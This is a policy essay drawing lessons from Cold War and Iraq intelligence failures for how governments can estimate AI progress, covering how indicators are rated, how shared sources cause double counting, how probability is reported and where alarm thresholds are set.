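In October 1946 the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates forecast that the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes the agency's later projections as "more precise but less accurate". By July 1948 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest that was even "remotely possible", according to Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. It repeated these dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. According to the National Security Archive, a research organisation that publishes declassified documents, the office's analysts had so little contact with the scientific side of intelligence that they gave mid-1953 again in a paper three days before President Truman announced the test.

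The analysts estimated Soviet uranium reserves from prewar geological surveys, assumed that export controls were working, and concluded that the country had too little uranium metal for more than a small pilot reactor. But in January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. American factories made three to five tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was in making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts noticed that the report conflicted with their estimate, but they relied on the geological surveys. The Soviet Union was mining lower-grade ore in the Urals that the surveys had missed.

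Steury also blames mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival will do things as one's own side would. In July 1949, American analysts had evidence that the Soviets had finished a plant for extracting plutonium. In an estimate published by the National Security Archive, they suggested that the Soviets might have built it before they had anything to extract, "as we did during the war". But a Soviet reactor built to produce plutonium had been running since June 1948, according to a review of David Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books.

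Yet the American timetable was a surprisingly good guide. The United States took 31 months to get from its first experimental reactor, in December 1942, to its first bomb test. In June 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviets had only just reached the reactor stage, and added 31 months to get January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet test. The Soviet reactor had actually started in December 1946, and adding 31 months to that gives July 1949, a month before the real test. The analysts dated the reactor six months too late, and then chose 1953 as the most probable date for a test because of the uranium figures.

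British intelligence also relied on the supposed uranium shortage when it predicted a bomb by January 1951, so the allies' agreement that the bomb was still some way off was weak evidence. Similarly, estimates of Huawei's chip output based on its supply of high-bandwidth memory will be too low if Huawei has an unnoticed source of memory. An analyst could look for an equivalent of the calcium, such as a large purchase that makes sense only if Huawei is making more chips than expected.

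### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in 1957, American officials feared that it would soon have far more of them than the United States. The table shows their estimates of how many missiles the Soviets would have on launchers by mid-1961. The 1960 figures come from a CIA official's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

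| Estimate | Soviet missiles on launchers, mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| National estimate for 1959 | 140–200 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 |
| National estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| National estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |

Analysts knew that the Soviets had a working missile and could build more, but not how many they were building. So they reasoned from what Soviet planners might want. In one estimate, since published by the State Department, they set out three possible programmes and worked out when each would threaten American cities and bomber bases. A June 1961 paper on the evidence for Soviet deployment had headings for "suitable regions" and "suspected areas" but none for confirmed sites (CIA 1961). Worst-case projection is the error of treating what a rival could do as a forecast of what it will do. The analysts did include a smaller programme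 among their three, but even the lowest figure in 1960 was far too high.

The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) reports that by September analysts had made the "first positive identification" of sites where the Soviets were deploying long-range missiles. They also had better evidence from the test range, where the Soviets were developing new types. A CIA essay gives spies and intercepted communications equal credit with satellites, which are usually credited with ending the dispute. The Soviet Union had deployed only a handful of its first missile, which was too bulky for wide use, and was waiting for better ones.

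Institutional interest may also have influenced the estimates. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a big American build-up of missiles and bombers, gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The order was the same in the forecasts for mid-1963, with the Air Force expecting 700 missiles, the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200. This pattern is suspicious but doesn't prove what motivated the estimates. The Army and Navy may have come closest partly because a low number suited them.

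An analyst who finds a data centre big enough to train a much larger model could repeat the mistake by assuming the developer is training one. The developer may be waiting for better chips, as the Soviet Union waited for better missiles.

### Missing physics papers

In 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to resume Soviet research.

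Flyorov knew the field well enough to find it odd that the leading researchers on uranium fission, a new and exciting subject, had all stopped publishing at the same time. But the silence had started before there was much of a bomb programme to hide. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how one group of physicists tried to restrict publication in the spring of 1939 because they foresaw the power of nuclear weapons. Someone who inferred a bomb programme from the first missing papers, using Flyorov's reasoning, would have been too early.

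Soviet physicists had also stopped publishing nuclear research, because the country suspended it in 1941 when most of them were needed for other war work. An American who applied Flyorov's reasoning to Soviet journals in early 1942 would have inferred a bomb project that did not yet exist. Similarly, an AI company that stops publishing research may be keeping it secret or may have stopped doing it.

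Flerov's letter may not have changed much. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Soviet intelligence had also obtained a British government committee's report that a bomb was feasible, which was far stronger evidence than an absence of published papers. Even so, Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, feared that the British had planted the report. When the spy Klaus Fuchs later described the plutonium bomb, Soviet scientists checked everything themselves.

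### Curveball

American intelligence agencies were much less careful with an Iraqi code-named "Curveball", who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. Earlier the agencies had thought only that Iraq could have biological weapons, but in October 2002 they stated with "high confidence" that it did. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles or mobile factories. Iraq appears to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991.

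The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, the presidential inquiry into the failure, shows how heavily the agencies relied on one man, Curveball. He supplied about 100 reports on the mobile factories. Three other sources supplied one each, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had already issued a notice that one of the three was a fabricator. The agencies still attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources". German intelligence would not let the Americans question Curveball, and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which passed on his reports, did not try to verify who he was or what he could have known. Analysts called him "credible", meaning that his descriptions were technically plausible, but most readers would have thought it meant he was trustworthy.

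Satellite images contradicted him by showing a wall across the route he said the mobile factories took. Analysts set this aside, speculating that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. Hardly anything can change analysts' minds once they count missing evidence as proof of concealment. The CIA did this with the mobile factories, telling a senior official that "years of fruitless searches" by United Nations inspectors "indicate they are well hidden".

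Analysts had some reason to suspect deception. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, but Iraq later admitted to 30,165. After underestimating by a factor of 30, they overcorrected. Institutional interest made this worse. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) argues that the CIA's weapons analysts had a stake in Curveball's credibility because they had already used his claims. The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgements.

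Several CIA officers had doubts, though participants dispute who told whom about them. The head of the division that dealt with the Germans at first thought the problem was "no big deal", because he assumed that other sources supported the claim. Analysts could easily make the same assumption about AI. For example, the reports of China's travel limits all came from one Bloomberg article.

### Pasechnik

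Governments are sometimes right to rely on an insider. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described a network of secret laboratories that employed several thousand people to develop biological weapons (Wright, 2001, *Vladimir Pasechnik*). The laboratories belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to do civilian work.

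Western agencies already suspected a Soviet programme. The CIA had blamed weapons research for a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, according to The Spectator (1993). In the 1980s the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* stated that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty that bans such weapons. But the same booklet accused the Soviets of supplying toxins to allies in Southeast Asia, a claim that independent scientists strongly disputed, so sceptics had some reason to doubt the rest. Pasechnik overturned earlier judgements about the size and ambition of the programme, which was also developing genetically engineered pathogens. Another senior defector, Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's first deputy chief, later supported his account. Alibek's book *Biohazard* put the number of sites at more than forty.

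Analysts could not have told from the stories alone that Pasechnik was reliable and Curveball was not. Both men described a hidden biological programme and confirmed what many in the West already believed. Pasechnik's account was easier to check, because British intelligence could establish who he was and question him directly over several years, and a second defector from the same programme had his own knowledge of it. Even so, Pasechnik could not reveal everything, since Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about the highest-level military decisions.

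### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In several ways, AI is easier to assess than secret weapons programmes were. Foreign analysts can buy access to most AI models and test them, which they could not do with Soviet missiles. Customers will soon complain if a company exaggerates what its products can do, whereas the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev could boast about missiles he did not have. Much of the evidence on chips, data centres and staff is public. Many of the leading developers are also domestic companies, so their governments can ask them for the kind of dates and figures that Cold War analysts had to guess.

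These advantages are smaller for foreign developers, and they mostly disappear when any developer keeps its best model to itself. Satellite images would not reveal a better training method, which may exist only as a few pages of code, or a finished model, which fits on a handful of hard drives.

It is also harder to say what evidence would settle an argument about AI. A bomb test is a single event that scatters radioactive debris, and analysts who found missile sites could count the launchers. Nothing comparable marks the point at which AI begins to drive its own progress. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR remained quite uncertain how much the company's progress had sped up. So although better access would reduce the risk of another Curveball, analysts could still easily see what they expect or what suits their employer. Formal methods for weighing evidence can reduce that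 risk too.

The most important difference between AI and the Soviet missile programme is probably speed. Analysts were debating the pace of the missile programme in December 1957 but did not produce a roughly correct estimate until September 1961. That estimate was still useful because the Soviet Union had deployed so few missiles by then. If AI time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow about 2,400-fold over the same 45 months, so an equally late estimate would describe models that had long been obsolete.

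## How should analysts combine indicators that disagree?

In late 2026 the main indicators of AI progress disagreed. The best scores among released models had risen at about the same pace before and after November 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled, and daily code per engineer at Anthropic was over 45 times its 2024 level. All three could be accurate, since they measure different things. An analyst has to decide how much weight to give each one and whether figures that agree come from the same source.

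### Rating the evidence

The table rates each kind of evidence and lists which of the four basic questions (level, rate, acceleration and cause) it can help answer. In the table, "independence" means independence from the developer.

| Evidence | Timeliness | Independence | Ease of manipulation | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Early, often by a year or more | High | Low for large sites | Level, roughly; cause, in part |
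| Talent | Early for job moves, late for headcounts | Fairly high | Moderate | Cause, weakly |
| Released models | Late, by however long the developer waits | High if outsiders write the tests | Moderate | Level and rate; acceleration after about a year |
| Company figures | Weeks or months old | Low | High | All four, but cause weakly |
| Inside knowledge | Sometimes immediate, always irregular | Moderate at best | Moderate | All four, cause least reliably |

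Compute is a useful early indicator because builders start on a data centre long before anyone trains a model in it, and several hundred megawatts of cooling equipment are hard to fake. Sarma and colleagues give compute trends and capital investment their top rating for robustness, which covers how consistent and independent a signal is but not how well it predicts when a capability will arrive. Compute data helps analysts explain progress mainly by ruling out causes. If a company's training compute has grown no faster than before, bigger training runs can't explain why its models are improving faster.

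Talent is the weakest of the five indicators, because researchers' moves are only weak evidence of a company's plans and headcounts leave out the work that AI does. Travel limits and author lists that include minor contributors also distort the record, even when nobody is trying to mislead foreign analysts.

Released models provide the best evidence of how capable AI is because outsiders can test them. A test's independence depends on who has seen the questions. OpenAI funded the benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who contributed to it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

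Company figures are the most current evidence published regularly, but a company can mislead without saying anything false because it chooses what to measure. Inside knowledge is more detailed, but even evaluators who see raw records depend on the company to provide them. A lone informant deserves much less trust until someone confirms the story, as the Curveball case showed.

### Competing hypotheses

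Analysts tend to pick the explanation they find most plausible and then look for evidence that fits it. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) proposes a remedy that American intelligence agencies still teach, described in eight steps in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. The analyst lists the possible explanations, lists the evidence (including evidence that ought to exist but doesn't), and puts both into a matrix. The analyst then drops any evidence that fits every explanation, tries to disprove each explanation, and checks how far the result depends on a few pieces of evidence. Finally, the analyst reports how likely each explanation is and names future signs that would change the judgement.

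If a company's models appear to be improving faster, the cause could be extra resources, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, or an artefact of measurement.

| Evidence | More resources | Feedback loop | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the company's code | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| New private tests show the same acceleration | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |
| Training compute grew no faster than before | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
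| The pace keeps rising with chips and staff fixed | Conflicts strongly | Fits | Fits |

The analyst should drop the first row because it doesn't help distinguish between the explanations, even though it is one of the most widely quoted facts about AI research. The second and third rows are worth collecting. The last row would be the most valuable, but no company has run the experiment, which requires holding its chips and staff fixed.

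An adversary may also be hiding or faking evidence. Heuer advised analysts to keep the possibility of deception open even when they have seen no sign of it, because good deception leaves few signs. This advice is sound as long as they don't treat a lack of evidence as a sign of deception, which is the mistake analysts made about Iraq's mobile factories. Analysts could also mark each item in the matrix by how easy it is to fake, since a job advertisement, for example, is far easier to fake than a power station.

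Experiments haven't supported the chapter's claim that the method is "surprisingly effective". Across six experiments, it improved judgement little or not at all overall, and may have done some harm. In one of them, intelligence analysts who used it gave slightly less accurate probabilities than analysts who used no special method. One weakness is that counting conflicts ignores how likely each explanation was to begin with. The matrix is still a convenient record of what an analyst considered, but agencies shouldn't use it to calculate the answer.

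### Counting one source three times

A refinement in the same chapter replaces "fits" and "conflicts" with a number: the chance of seeing the evidence if the explanation were true. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines those numbers with the starting probabilities:

new probability ∝ old probability × chance of the evidence if the explanation is true

The figures in this example are illustrative. An analyst who has seen public benchmark scores rise faster gives a 50% chance that extra resources are the main cause, 20% that a feedback loop is, and 30% that the change is an artefact. The analyst then receives a report that progress on the company's private index has doubled, although training compute grew at its usual rate. The analyst thinks such a report would be 60% likely if there were a feedback loop. It would be 30% likely if the cause were resources, since extra staff or experiments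 could have the same effect, and 10% likely if the change were an artefact, since a fault in public tests probably wouldn't carry over to private ones.

Multiplying gives 0.15 for resources, 0.12 for the loop and 0.03 for the artefact. Dividing each by their total, 0.30, gives 50%, 40% and 10%. Two more reports then say the same thing, one from an outside evaluator and one from an allied government.

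| | More resources | Feedback loop | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of the report if true | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| After one report | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| After three independent reports | 24% | 76% | 0.5% |
| After three reports based on one index | 50% | 40% | 10% |

If each report comes from separate tests and records, the analyst can repeat the multiplication for each one, and a feedback loop becomes clearly the most likely explanation. But if the evaluator and the allied government both took their figure from the company's index, they would have reported a doubling whatever its cause. The second and third reports are then equally likely under every explanation, so they don't change the probabilities. An analyst who missed this would nearly double the probability of a feedback loop. The worse mistake is probably in the last column, where the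 chance that nothing has really changed falls from one in ten to one in 200.

Something similar could easily happen with real documents. In November 2026, Anthropic's securities filing, METR's assessment and the AI Security Institute's letter to the prime minister all discussed faster progress and relied at least partly on Anthropic's data. METR also interviewed staff and reanalysed the scores, and the letter also used figures from OpenAI, so the later documents deserve some extra weight, but much less than separate measurements would. A sensible routine is to trace every claim back to its raw data, group the claims that share data, and update once for each group.

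### Probability and confidence

American intelligence agencies have a rule for reporting such judgements. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, assigns probability ranges to seven expressions in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). They include "almost no chance" (1–5%), "very unlikely" (5–20%), "unlikely" (20–45%), "roughly even chance" (45–55%), "likely" (55–80%) and "almost certain" (95–99%).

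Confidence is separate from probability and describes the quality and quantity of the evidence, the reasoning, and how well the analyst understands the subject. An analyst can have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, or low confidence in a guess that a foreign laboratory has an 80% chance of success. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

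The rule followed a notorious failure, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. The National Intelligence University notes that the estimate used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required checks on whether agencies express uncertainty properly. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the US intelligence community's website, the director approved the standards again in June 2023.

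In the example, double counting changes the verdict on the feedback loop from "unlikely" (40%) to "likely" (76%). A correct report might read: "A feedback loop is unlikely to be the main cause of the acceleration. Confidence in this judgement is low because it depends on one company's index. Private tests by a government would strengthen or weaken it." The report should also include the number, because many ministers would take "unlikely" to mean they can ignore the possibility, and they shouldn't ignore a 40% chance.

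### CSET's indicators and RAND's dashboard

The most developed list of indicators came out of the July 2025 workshop at CSET. Toner and colleagues included 14 and marked those that seemed especially valuable and those that seemed especially feasible to collect.

| | Marked feasible | Not marked feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Marked valuable | Length of tasks AI can do; measured pace of AI research; researchers' impressions | Ability at "messy" tasks; learning new facts and skills while working; size and sophistication of tasks that staff delegate to AI |
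| Not marked valuable | Benchmarks for engineering; benchmarks for running experiments; gap between internal and released models | Benchmarks for ideas; benchmarks for strategy and leadership; division of research spending; hiring patterns; new kinds of work that people take on |

Messy tasks have vague instructions, a lot of context, other people to deal with, or no clear measure of success. Most real research is messy in this way, unlike most benchmarks.

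Some of the ratings already look out of date. Task length was a useful measure and feasible to track in 2025, but by the spring of 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. The size of delegated tasks has become easier to track because OpenAI now publishes success rates for them. The gap between internal and released models should be simple to report because it needs only two dates, but companies rarely provide both.

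Leaving research spending unmarked is harder to defend, because governments need that breakdown to tell whether a feedback loop could sustain itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that policymakers should consider making companies report the breakdown, along with the share of research contributions that come from AI and the pace of efficiency gains. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, co-wrote the paper, so at least some senior people in the industry would accept mandatory reporting in principle.

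In a RAND proposal, Sarma and colleagues describe a dashboard of leading indicators that would extend Epoch AI's public data on compute, power and training costs. It would add a standard measure of AI's contribution to AI research, such as the share of research engineering tasks that agents complete. It would also summarise companies' tests for dangerous capabilities and, where possible, show how widely autonomous agents are used in critical systems.

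Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments are too slow if transformative AI could arrive within a few years. They expect monitoring to look more like quantitative finance, with several statistical models using frequent data on spending, benchmark results, hiring and the mood in technical communities. Human analysts would adjust the results. Because much of the best data is secret, they suggest that companies run these models themselves and share standardised outputs with regulators.

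That last suggestion would make the data more timely but less independent. A government would see a number each week but could not check how the company produced it, and five companies' numbers might not be comparable. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that their metrics work best in combination, which is also true of the dashboard. But neither CSET's list nor RAND's dashboard has a rule for interpreting indicators that conflict or for spotting those that share a source.

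Both also leave open what is causing progress to speed up, because they would mostly show that AI does more research and that models are improving, without linking the two. Foreign developers are another gap. Toner and colleagues only briefly suggest that governments consider intelligence collection, and RAND's dashboard depends heavily on data that a foreign company would have no reason to send.

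### A domestic company that grants access

Anthropic is the best-documented example of a company that gives outsiders access. Analysts judging its pace rely mainly on its models' scores, dated by when staff first used each model, and on the growth of its training compute. As in METR's assessment, these records can largely rule out release dates and bigger training runs as explanations for the pace. Interviews with staff then help show whether AI could plausibly explain it instead. Satellite images and researchers' online profiles add little, although they can help check whether the company is honest about its chips and staff.

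Even so, the estimate spans an almost sevenfold range. METR guessed that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration and considered speedup factors of 1.3 to 3 plausible. On those assumptions, AI adds between 0.24 and 1.6 times the company's old pace.

In the directive's terms, it is likely that Anthropic's progress has sped up and that AI is the largest single cause. Analysts can reasonably have moderate confidence in the direction of the change but should have low confidence in its size. Both judgements depend on one group's reading of one company's records. A government with access could narrow the range most quickly by running its own private tests on several generations of internal models. To learn whether the acceleration would continue without more chips and staff, it would need the kind of trial between research teams described earlier.

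### A foreign developer that does not

For a Chinese company such as Moonshot or DeepSeek, analysts can judge progress from tests of released models and use estimates of compute to check whether the result is plausible. Most independent tests in 2026 put the best Chinese releases four to eight months behind American ones. That gap doesn't account for the time a model spends inside the company before release. If we assume this delay is between zero and six months, the developer's best internal model could be anywhere from eight months behind the best American release to two months ahead of it. At 14 index points a year, that ten-month range equals about 12 points.

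Acceleration is even harder to estimate because the delay may change. If released models gain 14 points in a year, internal models have gained 18.7 points if the delay grew by three months, but only 11.2 if it shrank by the same amount. Steady progress in released models is therefore compatible with an acceleration factor anywhere from 0.8 to 1.33, before allowing for any error in the scores.

The matrix also needs a fourth column for distillation, because the company may be speeding up by distilling American models that are themselves improving faster. All four explanations (resources, a feedback loop, an artefact and distillation) would produce much the same sequence of releases. Estimates of Chinese compute are too uncertain to rule out resources, and information about researchers' careers can't distinguish between the other three. An intercepted message or a well-placed source might,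 but analysts would need to confirm that evidence independently.

A government can say roughly how good a foreign developer's released models are, with fairly high confidence. It can say much less about the developer's unreleased models, and almost nothing reliable about why they are improving. An honest assessment would give the probability of each explanation and admit that the evidence has barely changed the analyst's initial estimates.

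### Where to set the alarm

A government usually has to act before such questions are settled. Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm and L the extra cost of acting too late on a real one. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of the danger, p, satisfies

p > F / (F + L)

If acting late would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 10%. If the two would do equal harm, it is 50%. In the earlier example, a correct estimate of 40% would justify a measure with the 10% threshold but not one with the 50% threshold, while the 76% produced by double-counting would justify both.

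The strength of evidence governments need should depend on the policy response. Asking a company for more data imposes little burden, so even a small chance of a feedback loop would justify it. Stopping a training run is much more disruptive and should require stronger evidence. Sarma and colleagues also recommend different triggers for different policies. A model's demonstrated capabilities should trigger security measures, even before release. Help for displaced workers can wait until effects appear in the labour market, provided governments have already built the system to deliver it.

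People tend to misjudge both harms. The harm from a late warning is vivid and easy to blame on someone, while the harm from a false alarm is less visible because it comes through research that nobody pursues and compliance costs that small companies can't afford. As Sarma and colleagues point out, an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. In the formula, an unlimited L lowers the threshold to zero, so the alarm stays on whatever the indicators show.

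Combining indicators can reduce false alarms. Suppose a government watches five indicators, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year and a 60% chance of detecting a real acceleration (again, invented figures).

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a real acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five independent indicators | 41% | 99% |
| Any two of five independent indicators | 8% | 91% |
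| Five indicators that all depend on one index | 10% | 60% |

If analysts require two indicators instead of one before raising an alarm, they avoid most false alarms and miss few additional real advances. This benefit disappears if the indicators share a source, because they will then be right or wrong together.

The alarm must also leave time to respond. If a measure doubles every four months and the response takes eight, the alarm has to go off at a quarter of the dangerous level. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, write that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. At the same pace, two years' notice would require an alarm at one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level. The evidence would still be very ambiguous then, so preparations that slow can't sensibly wait for an alarm.

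Whether a proposed threshold has been met can depend heavily on its wording. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing long-term plans if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic passed that point long ago if the measure is the share of code written by AI. But the share of work that Claude leads was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. That share would reach 50% around February 2027 if it kept rising in a straight line, or in October 2026 if it followed an S-shaped curve.

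Clymer and colleagues define a similar threshold, under which AI automates most of a laboratory's internal research once losing its AI agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. In OpenAI's staff survey, the median answer to a rather similar question was 40% of a team. If staff can judge this accurately, the company is already close to the threshold.

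Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". Sarma and colleagues also advise against automatic trip wires, because AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, and people argued about what each one meant without any dramatic change in policy. But a threshold with no consequences is easy to ignore. A reasonable compromise is to require a review by a fixed date when a threshold is crossed, but leave the response open.

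### When rules depend on a measure

Measures tend to become less reliable when consequences are attached to them, an effect known as Goodhart's law. For example, the Llama 4 Maverick model that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the version it released. Meta stood to gain only a better ranking, whereas a rule that could delay a product would give companies a much stronger motive, in this case to look less capable. Anthropic said publicly that its speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two when a private indicator stood at 1.97, which suggests how a threshold can affect the way a company describes its progress.

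Companies can game a measure without lying. If a rule applied once AI led half of a company's research, managers could have a person sign off on more tasks and record those tasks as human-led. If the rule depended on a staff survey, employees would know that their answers might bring the company under it. Regulators could instead rely on records that are hard to alter, such as chip purchases and the logs that show when staff first used a model.

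Tests stay useful for longer if developers can't prepare for them. Sarma and colleagues favour questions that change every month, tests that a program generates on the spot, and private question sets under strict access controls. Changing the questions makes scores harder to compare over time, so testers would have to run some older models on each new set.

Keeping a few indicators out of the rules would also help. If the regulated measure levelled off just below its threshold while the others kept rising, officials would have a good reason to inspect the company's records.
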